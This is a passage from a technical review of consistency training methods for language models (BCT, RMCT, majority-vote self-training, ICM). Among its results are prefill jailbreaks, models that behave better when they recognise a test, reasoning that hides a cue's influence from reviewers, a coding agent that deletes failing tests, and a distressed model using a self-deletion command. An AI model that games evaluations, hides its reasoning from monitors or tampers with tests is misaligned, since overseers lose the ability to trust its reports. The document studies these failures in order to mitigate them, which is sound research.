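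Attention consistency training (AttCT) reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's attention weights on the plain and cued prompts. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens with weights that add up to one. For example, a head might divide its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between "nitrogen" and "oxygen" in the plain prompt, and 0.4 to 0.6 after the user mentions oxygen. The divergence is then about 0.05, and it falls to zero when the user's remark no longer changes the weights.

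The table compares the methods on several faults. All figures are percentages or percentage points except the harmlessness scores, which are out of 100.

| Test | Before training | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of a user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Extra compliance when an attacker writes the start of the reply, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | – | 46.0 |
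| Answers that adopt the identity of a harmful figure | 93 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Safety of answers after facts about harmless figures (higher is better) | 90 | 100 | 96 | 60 | 98 |
| Highly distressed replies after repeated rejection, Gemma 3 27B | 62.4 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 84.8 |

The sycophancy result contradicts the Google DeepMind study, in which BCT and ACT helped Gemma 3 27B about equally. Averaged over five models, BCT left 95% of the suggestion's influence on MMLU in place, while ACT left 3%, AttCT 8.5% and MLPCT 10%. A difference in training may explain the disagreement. Gautam and colleagues trained small adapters for one pass through 4,000 prompts, which may have been too little for BCT, while Irpan and colleagues trained the attention parameters directly and tuned the learning rate for each method.

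None of these methods solved sycophancy in general. On a separate test of whether models echo a user's political and philosophical views, average agreement fell only from 90% to between 78% and 84%. A model with no sycophancy would agree 50% of the time.

BCT also failed to repeat its earlier success against jailbreaks. The attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 51% on Gemma 3 27B and barely changed on average across the five models. The filter left only 65 to 175 harmful requests per model, so there was again less training data. AttCT cut the attack success rate to 24% on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B.

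The three internal methods seem to make much the same change. Training on any one of them lowered the losses of the other two, and on Gemma 3 4B they shifted the activations in similar directions. BCT shifted them in a different direction, which fits what Irpan and colleagues found. Gautam and colleagues also copied a single residual-stream activation from the ACT model into the original model. On questions where the original model had followed the user's wrong suggestion and the ACT model had not, this corrected 78% of the answers. Training with two of the methods, together or in turn, gave no consistent improvement over the better of the two alone.

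### When the prompts have no matching parts

BCT did much better than the internal methods on faults that don't come from a few extra words before a question, such as prefill attacks. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, for example an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. A model's activations at each point don't depend on later text, so its activations on the user's request are identical with or without this opening. The internal methods match those activations, so they have no difference to reduce.

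For this attack, Gautam and colleagues changed BCT to compare probabilities instead of copying a response. At every position in the attacker's opening, they trained the model towards the next-token probabilities it would have had at the start of a normal reply. This eliminated the extra compliance on both models they tested. They also added a small loss on refusals from an existing dataset, so the improvement may not be due entirely to agreement with the plain prompt.

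Another fault is that a model can gradually take on a person's identity and views when a prompt lists harmless facts about that person's life. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures. BCT stopped the model from adopting any of their identities, but this result is less impressive because the four test questions were also among the 19 used in training. BCT's safety score was exactly 100 for all 44 figures, and MLPCT's was exactly 60 for all 20 harmless ones, so each model may have given nearly the same answers regardless of the facts.

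In the frustration test, the user rejects every answer for 20 turns without saying what is wrong, and Gemma's replies become increasingly distressed. When the researchers gave the model a command for deleting itself, it used it in 42% of conversations based on ordinary requests. BCT reduced this to 2%. It trained the model on its own calm reply to the original request, which another model sometimes rewrote to suit the tone. The methods that match internal activations made distress more common on ordinary requests and changed it little on maths puzzles. Most of a 20-turn conversation has no counterpart in a prompt that contains only the opening request, so it is unclear what the activations should match.

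Training on calm replies had side effects. When facts about a harmful figure came after the question instead of before it, the BCT model became more willing to go along with them, and its average safety score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. The effect on jailbreaks is uncertain because the paper's main text reports that attack success rose from 49% to 87%, while the appendix gives the same two figures as the share of harmful requests refused, which would be a large improvement.

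The last extension uses BCT to remove a fault that depends on a particular instruction. Some developers use inoculation prompting, which fine-tunes a model on flawed data under an instruction that describes the flaw, so that the model shows the flaw only when it sees that instruction. Gautam and colleagues did this to three models with dangerous sports advice. The models then gave harmful answers to 28.9–40.4% of unrelated test questions when the instruction was present and to almost none when it was absent. The researchers sampled 200 answers without the instruction, then trained each model to give those answers when the instruction was present. Harmful answers fell by 96–100%, and paraphrases of the instruction rarely brought them back.

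When instructed to be malicious and evil, the trained models still gave harmful answers 11–17% of the time, according to a separate discussion of the experiment by Gautam and Shah. The original models averaged 60.1% under the same instructions, so the remaining harmful answers are probably ordinary obedience to a bad instruction.

Gautam and colleagues recommend internal matching for short additions to a prompt, and BCT for faults that develop over a whole response or conversation. That is a sensible starting point, but the choice is harder for jailbreaks because the two studies disagree about whether BCT works against them. Both studies mostly started from ordinary assistant models, but *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports that consistency training tends to amplify sycophancy in models deliberately trained to have faults.

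### Use in released models

No developer appears to have said publicly that it uses consistency training in a released model. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT for simplifying training and consider it easier than ACT to use in production because it doesn't require access to activations. But their Gemini results come from an experiment on a copy of the model, and they don't say that Google adopted the method.

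The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* mentions continuing work on jailbreak resistance without naming a technique. BCT is a form of fine-tuning, so it would be easy to fit into Google's existing process. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from its initial training and fine-tuning, and less from reinforcement learning. Google has also disclosed, in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, that it used human preference data in later training.

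## Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement

BCT trains a model to give the same response to a prompt with a cue as it wrote without the cue, so it penalises every difference between the two. This includes sentences such as "the user suggests oxygen, but that seems wrong", because the prompt without the cue contains no suggestion to discuss. Reinforcement learning can leave the reasoning unconstrained and compare only the final answers. A program extracts the model's final answer, and the reward depends on how consistent it is with the model's answers to related prompts.

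In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reduce sycophancy without discouraging the model from mentioning the user's opinion. They call their method rate matching consistency training (RMCT).

### Matching rates

For each question, RMCT works as follows:

1. Sample N responses to the plain prompt and N to the cued prompt. Imran and colleagues set N to 128.
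2. Check each response for one trait, with T = 1 if it has the trait and T = 0 if not. In their experiment, the trait was choosing the option that the cue favours.
3. Calculate the share of responses with the trait under each prompt. Call it p for the cued prompt and p_ref for the plain one, which serves as the reference.
4. Give each response to the cued prompt a reward r.
5. Update the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

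The reward is

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

Suppose the model chooses oxygen, the user's guess, in 60% of its responses to the cued prompt and 30% of its responses to the plain one. A cued response that chooses oxygen earns −0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.12, and any other cued response earns −0.3 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.18. If training overshoots and the cued rate drops to 10%, the signs reverse, so oxygen earns +0.18 and any other answer earns −0.02. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero, so the model can still split its responses between answers as long as it chooses oxygen equally often with and without the user's guess.

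On average, training on this reward reduces ½(p − p_ref)², half the squared gap between the rates. Estimating the rates from N sampled responses adds an error of order 1/N, which is small for N = 128.

The update in step 5 uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others in the same group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

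RMCT puts the responses to both versions of a question into one group. If the implementation then divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, the size of the gap cancels out. With a cued rate of 0.6, oxygen scores about −1.15 and other answers about +1.73, whether the reference rate is 0.3 or 0.55. Only the direction of the gap then matters, and estimating it reliably takes many samples when the gap is small.

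A developer could pull the rates for ten wordings towards their mean, or towards the lowest of them, instead of using a plain prompt as the reference. This helps with features that nobody can delete from a prompt, such as its language. For answers with more than two possible values, the developer can calculate the reward separately for each value and add the results.

Matching the rates does not guarantee a good rate, since the reference rate can drift during training. Imran and colleagues describe an optional extra reward that holds the reference rate near its starting value. They left this reward out of their experiments because the plain prompt does not reveal which option the cue will favour, though they did use a KL penalty. Like Irpan and colleagues, they needed an answer key to choose wrong options for the cues.

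### Mentioning the cue

Some developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch bad behaviour. A reviewer who sees "the argument the user quoted is convincing, so I'll go with B" knows what to check. If training removes that sentence but the quoted argument still influences the answer, the reviewer sees an ordinary case for B. Imran and colleagues call this obfuscation and tested whether BCT causes it.

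They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on LogiQA and HellaSwag questions with one kind of cue, in which the user passes on someone else's argument for a wrong option. They then tested the models on that cue and five others from the original BCT study, using multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult expert-level benchmark. Before training and without a cue, Llama answered 13% of these questions correctly and GPT-OSS answered 11%.

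The researchers counted how often adding a cue switched the answer to the option it favoured, and how many of those switched responses mentioned the cue. The table shows whether each measure rose or fell compared with the untrained model.

| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | GPT-OSS, BCT | GPT-OSS, RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches, trained cue | Large fall | Smaller fall | Large fall | Smaller fall |
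| Switches, average of five other cues | Fall | Similar fall | No clear change | Fall |
| Mentions, trained cue | Fall | No clear change | Fall | Fall |
| Mentions, average of five other cues | Fall | No clear change | Fall | Rise |

BCT did badly on GPT-OSS mainly because of one cue, a chat history in which the model appears to have already given a wrong answer. After BCT, the model was more likely to stick with that answer. Neither method significantly changed accuracy on the plain prompts.

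Imran and colleagues trained control models on pairs of identical plain prompts to check that fine-tuning alone did not suppress mentions of the cues. Models trained with the BCT version of this control still mentioned the cues about as often as before.

Some switches happen by chance, which complicates this way of measuring mentions. A model that ignores the cue and picks the favoured option 20% of the time on either prompt will still switch to it on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions, and in those responses there is no influence to mention. If training removes the real influence, chance switches make up more of the remaining switches, and the share of mentions falls without any obfuscation. This cannot explain the whole result, because on GPT-OSS, BCT barely changed the average number of switches for the untrained cues, yet mentions of those cues still fell. On Llama, the two methods reduced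 these switches about equally, but only BCT reduced the mentions.

Any text that would make no sense without the cue counts as a mention. A reviewer who didn't know which cue to look for would miss some of these mentions, so the loss of useful warnings under BCT may be smaller than the measured fall in mentions.

RMCT needs few questions but many responses. It used 64 questions, each in two versions, with 128 responses to each version, or 16,384 responses in total. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions. The researchers estimate that RMCT used about four times as much computation as BCT. In their preliminary tests, BCT needed at least 2,000 cued examples to reduce switching significantly, so RMCT might suit faults for which good pairs of prompts are hard to write.

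Rewarding only the outcome does not fully protect the reasoning from training pressure. If nearly every response that mentions the user's argument also follows it, a penalty on following it will discourage mentioning it too. Something like this may explain why GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often after RMCT. Imran and colleagues also cite evidence that training on final outputs can make a model's reasoning look safer, even when the reward does not depend on the reasoning.

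### Behaving alike in tests and in real use

Developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into other transcripts.

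One response is to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed substantially more signs of test awareness in traditional evaluations than in real use. With simulated deployments, all three measures of awareness were within 2.6 times their levels in real use. Consistency training instead lets the model notice the test and trains it to behave the same way regardless.

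In *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, written on the day Anthropic released that model, Tim Hua suggested first training a model to behave well in openly hypothetical scenarios, then using consistency training to get the same behaviour in realistic ones.

Jannes Elstner, who later helped develop RMCT, replied that BCT could make matters worse. A user's guess about oxygen is irrelevant to the answer, but "this is an evaluation" is true information about the model's situation. BCT would train the model to read it and write its reasoning as if it had not. Elstner worried that this might teach the model a general habit of omitting such information from its reasoning, and wondered whether reinforcement learning on the final action alone would avoid the problem.

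Developers would lose a warning sign they already use. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary use. Frequent mentions suggest that the evaluations are unrealistic. The report also cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. BCT could make that more common.

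RMCT has been proposed for this purpose, with prompts that resemble real use as the reference. Suppose a coding agent deletes failing tests in 2% of obvious evaluations and 10% of ordinary jobs. RMCT would train the agent to delete them in 10% of evaluations too. This makes its behaviour in evaluations worse, but the evaluations now show how the agent behaves in real jobs, and developers can use standard safety training to try to reduce both rates.

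They now advise only that developers release the original model and keep the consistency-trained copy for comparison. If the two behave very differently in an evaluation, the original may be reacting to signs that it is being tested. The difference would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because consistency training may have changed other behaviour as well.

They give this advice partly because a model might learn to game consistency training itself. The training adds pressure against behaving differently in tests, but it doesn't remove whatever caused that behavior. The easiest way for the model to satisfy both pressures may be to behave consistently only on prompts that resemble the consistency training and its tests. The developer would then measure equal rates and wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.

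Elstner describes a related failure that could occur even if the model does not recognize consistency training specifically. The model may come to treat every training prompt as a test, including the realistic ones. It would then behave equally well on both versions, the reward would fall to zero, and the model would have learned nothing about situations it takes to be real. RMCT's published experiments cover only sycophancy, so they do not show how likely either failure is.

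*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* trains models on synthetic documents about helping evaluators form accurate beliefs, to give a model that recognises a test a reason not to change its behaviour. This closed 70–100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use in five of seven settings. In GPT-4.1-mini the gap fell from 5% to zero, but it was small to begin with.

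### Rewarding agreement across reworded problems

RMCT's experiments could take their target from the plain prompt, but when a maths problem is reworded, no version is more trustworthy than the others. Researchers who train models on such problems usually use the majority answer as the target.

The simplest version uses a single wording of each problem. *TTRL* (2025) samples many answers to a problem, takes the most common one as a pseudo-label, and gives a reward of 1 to each response that matches it and 0 to the rest. A model that consistently misreads a particular wording therefore still gets the full reward.

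Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, take the pseudo-label from a different wording. A language model rewrites each problem, the model in training answers both versions several times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. Write x for the original problem and x′ for the rewording:

- A response to x earns 1 if it matches the majority answer to x′, and 0 otherwise.
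- A response to x′ earns 1 if it matches the majority answer to x, and 0 otherwise.

For example, the model might answer 12 in five of eight responses to the original question and 15 in the other three, but answer 15 in six of eight responses to the rewording and 12 in the other two. TTRL, applied to the original, would reward the five responses with 12. Co-rewarding would reward the three responses with 15 on the original and the two with 12 on the rewording. These rewards push the same parameters in opposite directions, so much of their effect should cancel. Training strongly reinforces an answer only when it is the most common answer to both wordings.

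Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant without rewording, in which a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions supplies the majority answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Training reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
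| Majority vote, one wording | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Co-rewarding, reworded problems | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Co-rewarding, slow average | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Co-rewarding, both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All the methods come fairly close to the results of training on correct answers. Much of the large gain on GSM8K probably comes from learning to present answers in the expected form, because GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and a model that solves 72.4% of MATH500 should not fail most of them for lack of mathematical ability.

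Rewording helped on three of the four tests compared with a plain majority vote, but the slow average helped by a similar amount without rewording. The benefit may come mostly from separating the pseudo-label from the responses it rewards. Zhang and colleagues say Co-rewarding makes collapse harder, but it does not remove the incentive, since a model that answers 0 to every problem still earns the full reward.

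Longer answers need a graded measure of agreement. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* counts the words and word pairs that answers share. In that paper's tests, a more sophisticated similarity measure achieved about the same consistency but required much more computation. Where correct answers exist, the method can also reward accuracy.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses entropy to compare how much information the responses contain, and also rewards informative responses to discourage generic advice. But two recommendations can contain equal amounts of information and contradict each other, so this reward could score "buy" and "sell" as consistent.

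Reinforcement learning can also reward equivariance, which means that the answer changes correctly when the input is transformed. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) does this for spatial reasoning, with a program that scores pairs of answers, one to the original input and one to a transformed version. For instance, if the model says a cup is to the left of a plate in a picture, it should say the cup is to the right in the mirror image. GRPO requires a reward for each response, so the method must convert the pair scores into individual rewards.

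### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Majority-vote training often works well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers, sampling 32 responses to each problem. On two of their three training sets, the model's best accuracy on unseen competition problems was about the same as when it was trained on correct answers. At its peak, accuracy was roughly double the starting model's.

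On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did when training on correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. When accuracy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The responses had become almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse.

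The model's reasoning sometimes stays correct even when its final answer is wrong. The 2026 paper *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates on science problems. The model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. It also derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Every response to each problem gives 0, so all of them earn the full reward.

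He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings would prevent this. They compared majority voting with four rewards for the model's own confidence, all on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and varied the batch size, the sampling temperature, the number of responses and the strength of the KL penalty. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. The KL penalty, which Pres and colleagues recommend as a safeguard, therefore only delayed the collapse.

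The confidence rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

The formula for the exact solution of reinforcement learning shows why agreement keeps growing. If the majority answer has probability p and earns a reward of 1, its new probability is

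p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction, whether or not the answer is correct. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, its most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

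### Why every problem gets the same answer

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model ends up answering 0 to every problem, and why He and colleagues found training stable with 128 problems or fewer and unstable with 512 or more. The explanation is based on parameters that affect every problem at once, such as a general tendency to answer 0. Growing confidence in each majority answer does not explain either result, and would lead to different answers for different problems.

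Each problem contributes only a small part of the training signal, so with more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to any one of them. The shared tendency receives the signal from all of them. While the model is undecided, a small random push towards 0 makes 0 the majority answer to a few more problems, which strengthens the push. In a simplified model with two possible answers, Ding calculates the number of problems at which this tips into collapse:

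N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F\* / F))

δ is the size of the initial random push and λ is how strongly the shared tendency affects each problem. F is the speed at which the model initially moves towards its favoured answer to a problem. With three sampled answers per problem and an initial probability p for the favoured answer, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), and its highest possible value F\* is about 0.096.

With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the simplified model starts to collapse at about 900 problems if it is initially 62% sure of its favoured answers, and at about 8,000 if it is 73% sure. Above 79%, it never collapses, because a confident model resists the shared push. This agrees with the finding that models that start out less confident fare worse.

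Ding tested the idea by training a small network on its own majority answers. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the formula was not good at predicting which runs would collapse, because the connections between problems changed during training.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) helps explain why majority voting works even when many of the votes are wrong. The paper compares the updates that majority answers and correct answers would produce from the same responses. On five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, within the margin of error. At ordinary batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's response to a problem comes from training on that problem, so a wrong majority answer has little effect on its own problem. Across a batch, unrelated errors cancel out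 while correct answers reinforce each other.

In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and the update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues then deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. Flipping up to 30% at random did not change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a single rule, which favoured short wrong responses over long correct ones, ruined the update.

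So majority voting can tolerate many errors if they are unrelated, but far fewer if they share a pattern. The errors still did some harm over a whole training run, since the model trained on correct answers finished with the more accurate majority answers.

### Delaying or preventing collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, along with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same point, so this small labelled sample was enough to decide when to stop.

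They also took all the pseudo-labels from the starting model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Fixed labels protect against collapse in the same way as BCT's fixed responses, but they can't improve as the model does.

Another remedy, which also needs no correct answers, is to train only on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO problems with the largest majorities, and the model did not collapse over three passes through the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the whole set with correct answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies a similar principle during training. Its method accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and on other problems it penalises answers that look unlikely.

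Ding tried rewarding variety among the answers in a batch, which discourages giving one answer to everything. In the small network, this stopped the drift towards a single answer, but the answers developed another shared pattern and accuracy still fell. A developer who checks only for identical answers could miss this kind of collapse.

Other methods bring in evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check candidate answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. *Co-RL* (2026) has two models label problems for each other, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. He and colleagues consider outside checks more promising for long training runs, because a program that tests code or checks a proof does not become less reliable as the model changes. This works for maths and programming,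 but no such program can check an answer about which savings account to choose.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors that more sampling would fix from those it would not. A small sample can produce the wrong majority by chance, and their method makes smaller updates on problems where the vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest comparable method in 24 of 30 settings. They conclude that if the model's most common answer would be wrong even with unlimited samples, the error is generally undetectable without outside supervision.

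RMCT avoids one cause of collapse, because its reward stops once the rates match and never favours further certainty. But its experiments lasted only 16 updates, while the majority-vote models collapsed after hundreds. Whether RMCT would stay stable for that long is unknown.

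## Training reward models by consistency instead of ratings

When requests have no final answer to compare, developers normally train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The most direct replacement is to have a language model make the choices and use consistency to decide which ones to keep.

### Showing the answers in both orders

An ordinary reward model scores one answer at a time, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. A judge model reads two answers and picks the better one, and it may favour whichever comes first (or last) regardless of content. This is called position bias, and Chua and colleagues found it in GPT-3.5.

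Checking for it takes two prompts, one with answer A before answer B and one with B before A. The verdict should name the same answer both times, so the position it names should change. If y is +1 when the judge picks the answer shown first and −1 when it picks the other, then

y(B, A) = −y(A, B)

A judge that always picks the first answer breaks this rule on every pair. It would score about 50% on a benchmark that shows each pair once in random order, as would random guessing. If a judge gets credit only for being right in both orders, this one scores zero, while guessing independently each time scores 25% on average.

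*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this stricter scoring to RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons. The small model Qwen3-4B picked the better response 78.6% of the time under ordinary scoring, but only 69.7% when it had to be right in both orders. Reinforcement learning on human preference labels raised both figures but left the gap almost as wide (80.0% and 71.4%). The paper's own method, which rewards a judge for agreeing with itself, narrowed the gap to about six points (80.3% and 74.2%). The paper doesn't describe training on swapped pairs, so the smaller gap seems to be a by-product of steadier verdicts.

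Swapped pairs can also supply training labels directly. The judge's score for a claim is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". Suppose a real preference for A adds 0.4 to the score of "A is better than B" and subtracts 0.4 from the score of the reverse claim, while position bias adds 1.0 to both. The scores are then 1.4 and 0.6. Both are positive, so the judge calls both claims true, even though they contradict each other. Comparing the scores cancels the bias and favors A. A developer can then label the higher-scoring claim true and the other false, and fine-tune the judge on both labeled claims.

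Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B on Alpaca, a set of user requests with two responses each. Fine-tuning on the model's own verdicts, corrected in this way, came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on human labels. They didn't measure position bias, so the size of the effect on it is unknown. The correction also can't remove a preference for a feature of the answer itself, such as its length. A judge that favors long answers will pick the longer one in both orders, and training will strengthen that preference.

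### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combine the swap rule with evidence of another kind. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and a pretrained model that nobody has yet tuned as an assistant. It searches for a set of true and false labels that maximises

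U(D) = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. P is the probability the model gives to label y_i for claim x_i, given all the other claims and their labels. A high sum means that one idea, such as helpfulness, explains all the labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, or marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. The weight α starts at 50.

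Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities in this table are invented. Each contradictory pair counts twice in I(D), because the formula goes through the claims in both orders.

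| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | α × sum of logs | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The swap rule eliminates the last row but does not distinguish among the other three. Mutual predictability eliminates the third row, because no single idea of harmlessness favours both honesty and hacking the tests. The mirror image of the top row would fit "more harmful" just as well as the top row fits "harmless", so the choice between them depends entirely on the model's existing understanding of the word "harmless".

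With these numbers, calling everything true gets the best score in spite of the penalty. Something similar happened in practice, where maximising U alone left many contradictions, so the search repairs them explicitly:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical link to a claim that already has a label. The search may also return to a labelled claim and reconsider it.
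3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and take the pair with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 2 has a 0.82 probability of being accepted at the first step and a 0.21 probability at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start.

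The swap rule is the only part of this procedure that requires consistency under a transformation. Mutual predictability links questions that share only the concept being judged, and Wen and colleagues credit it with most of the method's success. When they removed the logical rules, accuracy fell moderately on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every claim the same label. So the swap rule mainly prevents this collapse, and the pretrained model provides the information about which response is better.

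*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to trust that information. It treats a set of labels as more coherent when it has a shorter description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the labels down using the pretrained model's probabilities. Short descriptions are less likely to fit accidents in the data. The argument depends on the pretrained model being a good guide to the task, so the paper calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised.

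### Results against human and true labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on labels from three sources. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Task | Dataset's labels | Majority vote of GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

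Alpaca's training labels came from one rater per pair, while its test labels were the majority verdict of four. ICM therefore predicted a group's preferences slightly better than individual ratings did. On a different task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, as true labels did, while human annotators reached 60%.

The TruthfulQA figure needs a correction because, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out, the consistency rule for this dataset used the true labels. The rule required answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label, so if the model correctly labeled one answer as false, it could get the right label for several others from the rule.

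ICM fails when the model lacks the concept the developer wants. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because coherence couldn't reveal a private preference that the task description left out. In a short summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, they say that the method gives limited control over the resulting model, so people still have to write a task description or a list of principles.

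### A reward model and an assistant

In the first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons from the data used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 comparisons, and the final reward model was trained on the full set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the final reward model won 60% of head-to-head comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model. Both assistants were weak by commercial standards. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons against the assistant trained with the human-labelled reward model.

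The revised paper replaces this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model from 2025. Production examples are too long to fit hundreds of them into one prompt, so Wen and colleagues changed how they measured predictability. They split 5,000 comparisons into groups, fine-tuned the model on all but one group, and used it to relabel the group left out. Where two labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was more confident about.

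This time the reward model did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels, though it beat one trained on 512 by 6%. The human labels helped most on two difficult parts of RewardBench, where most of the other reward models scored close to chance. But after 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the two assistants scored about the same on average. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. It also learned faster, at 2.5 times the speed on chat.

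The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which human labels very probably helped to train. The experiment therefore trained one assistant without human preference labels, but probably still depended on them for evaluation. It is still the strongest evidence that a developer could train a general assistant with far fewer of these labels.

### Replications and harder tests

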